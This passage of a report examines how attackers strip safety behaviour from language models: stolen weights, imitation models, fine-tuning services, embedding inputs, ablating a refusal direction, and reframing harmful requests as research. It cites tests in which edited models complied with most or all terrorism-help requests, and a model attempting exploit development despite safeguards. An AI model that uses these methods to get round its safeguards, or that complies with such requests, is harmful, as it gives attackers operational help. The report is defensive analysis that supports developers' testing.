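Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do everything the user of an open model can. They can also optimise text on the stolen copy and send it to the developer's live service, where it should work unless the service's instructions or filters stop it. MITRE points out that attackers who work offline on a stolen copy are hard to detect. A developer that watches for thousands of strange prompts would see only the finished prompt.

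An attacker might instead try to reconstruct the model from its replies. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that exact reconstruction is impossible, although an attacker may be able to build a different model that performs similarly. Adversarial text found using the imitation might also work on the original, as may have happened with Vicuna and GPT-3.5. An activation edit probably wouldn't transfer, because the imitation is likely to use different coordinates.

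Vassilev and colleagues also describe an attack by Nicholas Carlini and others that recovered a small part of some commercial models. The attack revealed the number of dimensions in their activations and, up to symmetries such as rotation, the layer that converts final activations into token scores. This isn't enough to run GCG, which needs gradients through every layer. It also doesn't give the attacker the middle-layer activations that researchers usually use to compute a refusal direction.

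### Fine-tuning services and embedding inputs

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading examples. The company does the training and keeps the weights, so the customer changes the model's internals without seeing them. CTC Sentinel cites research from 2023 in which fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples, at a cost of a few dollars, removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model. But the company can inspect the examples, monitor the resulting model and withdraw it.

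Vassilev and colleagues count both fine-tuning services and downloadable weights as model control. The two are very different for activation attacks, because a customer of a fine-tuning service can't attach a hook to the model or record the activations needed to compute a refusal direction.

Software for running open models can often accept embeddings in place of text. If a company lets its users submit embeddings, an attacker can send a soft prompt without controlling the machine. The attacker still can't reach the deeper layers, and needs gradients from the same model or a closely related one to find the vectors, because soft prompts mostly failed to transfer between independently trained models. The risk is therefore mainly to hosted open models. Ordinary users of closed models have the most similar access when they upload an image, which the model also turns into input vectors, but they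 can produce only vectors that correspond to some image.

### Models with the refusals already removed

An attacker doesn't need to know how to edit a model if someone else has already done it. Once someone has ablated refusal in a model's weights, the change is saved in an ordinary model file, and anyone who downloads the file can type requests in plain language. CTC Sentinel reports that edited versions circulate on the same public repositories as the originals, and that people have stripped the safeguards from large open models within days of release. Researchers have demonstrated targeted removal of safeguards on Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

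Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, tested two of these publicly available models along with 25 others. It sent requests for help with terrorism, without a jailbreak, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. The two edited models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of replies were full refusals. Another 15% gave a warning and then the requested content. A judge that looks for refusal phrases could easily count those replies as refusals.

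These figures show how compliant the edited models are, but not how much the editing changed them, because Hadley doesn't give separate scores for the unedited versions. He uses "abliteration" for any removal of a model's ability to refuse and doesn't say how the makers of the two models did it, so the results aren't specifically about refusal directions. He also doesn't estimate how many people use such models. His organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, but he doesn't say whether any involved an edited model.

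Many attackers may not need access to a model's internals. In the same test, changing the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. That takes no technical skill and works through an ordinary chat window. When the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes evaluated the version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot itself was running, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop software exploits.

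### Why edit activations instead of fine-tuning?

Someone who holds the weights and only wants answers from that model has little reason to run a slow GCG search. They would realistically choose between fine-tuning and removing the refusal direction, and price hardly affects that choice. CTC Sentinel calls fine-tuning the cheapest route and cites a case where less than $200 of training on a single graphics card cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%. Arditi and colleagues spent even less to remove the refusal direction from a model of that size.

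For fine-tuning, an attacker usually collects harmful requests together with answers that comply. To edit the weights instead, the attacker has to compute the direction from example requests, but these don't need to come with harmful answers. Hadley writes that editing the weights needs no training data at all, which is true only in the sense that nothing gets trained.

The attacker can also adjust the strength of an edit made during the run, or leave it out of the next request, without changing the model file. Fine-tuning can teach the model new skills or restore knowledge that the developer tried to suppress, whereas removing a refusal direction only makes the model more willing to use what it can already do.

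Sources disagree about how much the edit damages a model's other abilities. *Weight Orthogonalization Attack Empowerment*, a database entry from the security company Promptfoo based on tests of six models, reports no loss of language or reasoning ability, in contrast to fine-tuning for jailbreaks. Hadley warns that edited models can get measurably worse and that the outcome is uncertain for the largest ones. Arditi and colleagues' results are closer to Promptfoo's account, but they come from models released by 2024. The damage probably depends on the model and on how carefully the attacker chooses the direction.

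An attacker with the weights can target internal representations and outputs in turn, or combine the two methods. The main advantage of having both is that a defence against one may not stop the other, as the tests of fine-tuning safeguards and representation rerouting suggest.

Developers could try the same methods before they release a model, while they can still decide to withhold it. Hadley proposes that they try to remove their own models' refusals and publish the results, and knows of no major open-weight release that has included such a test.
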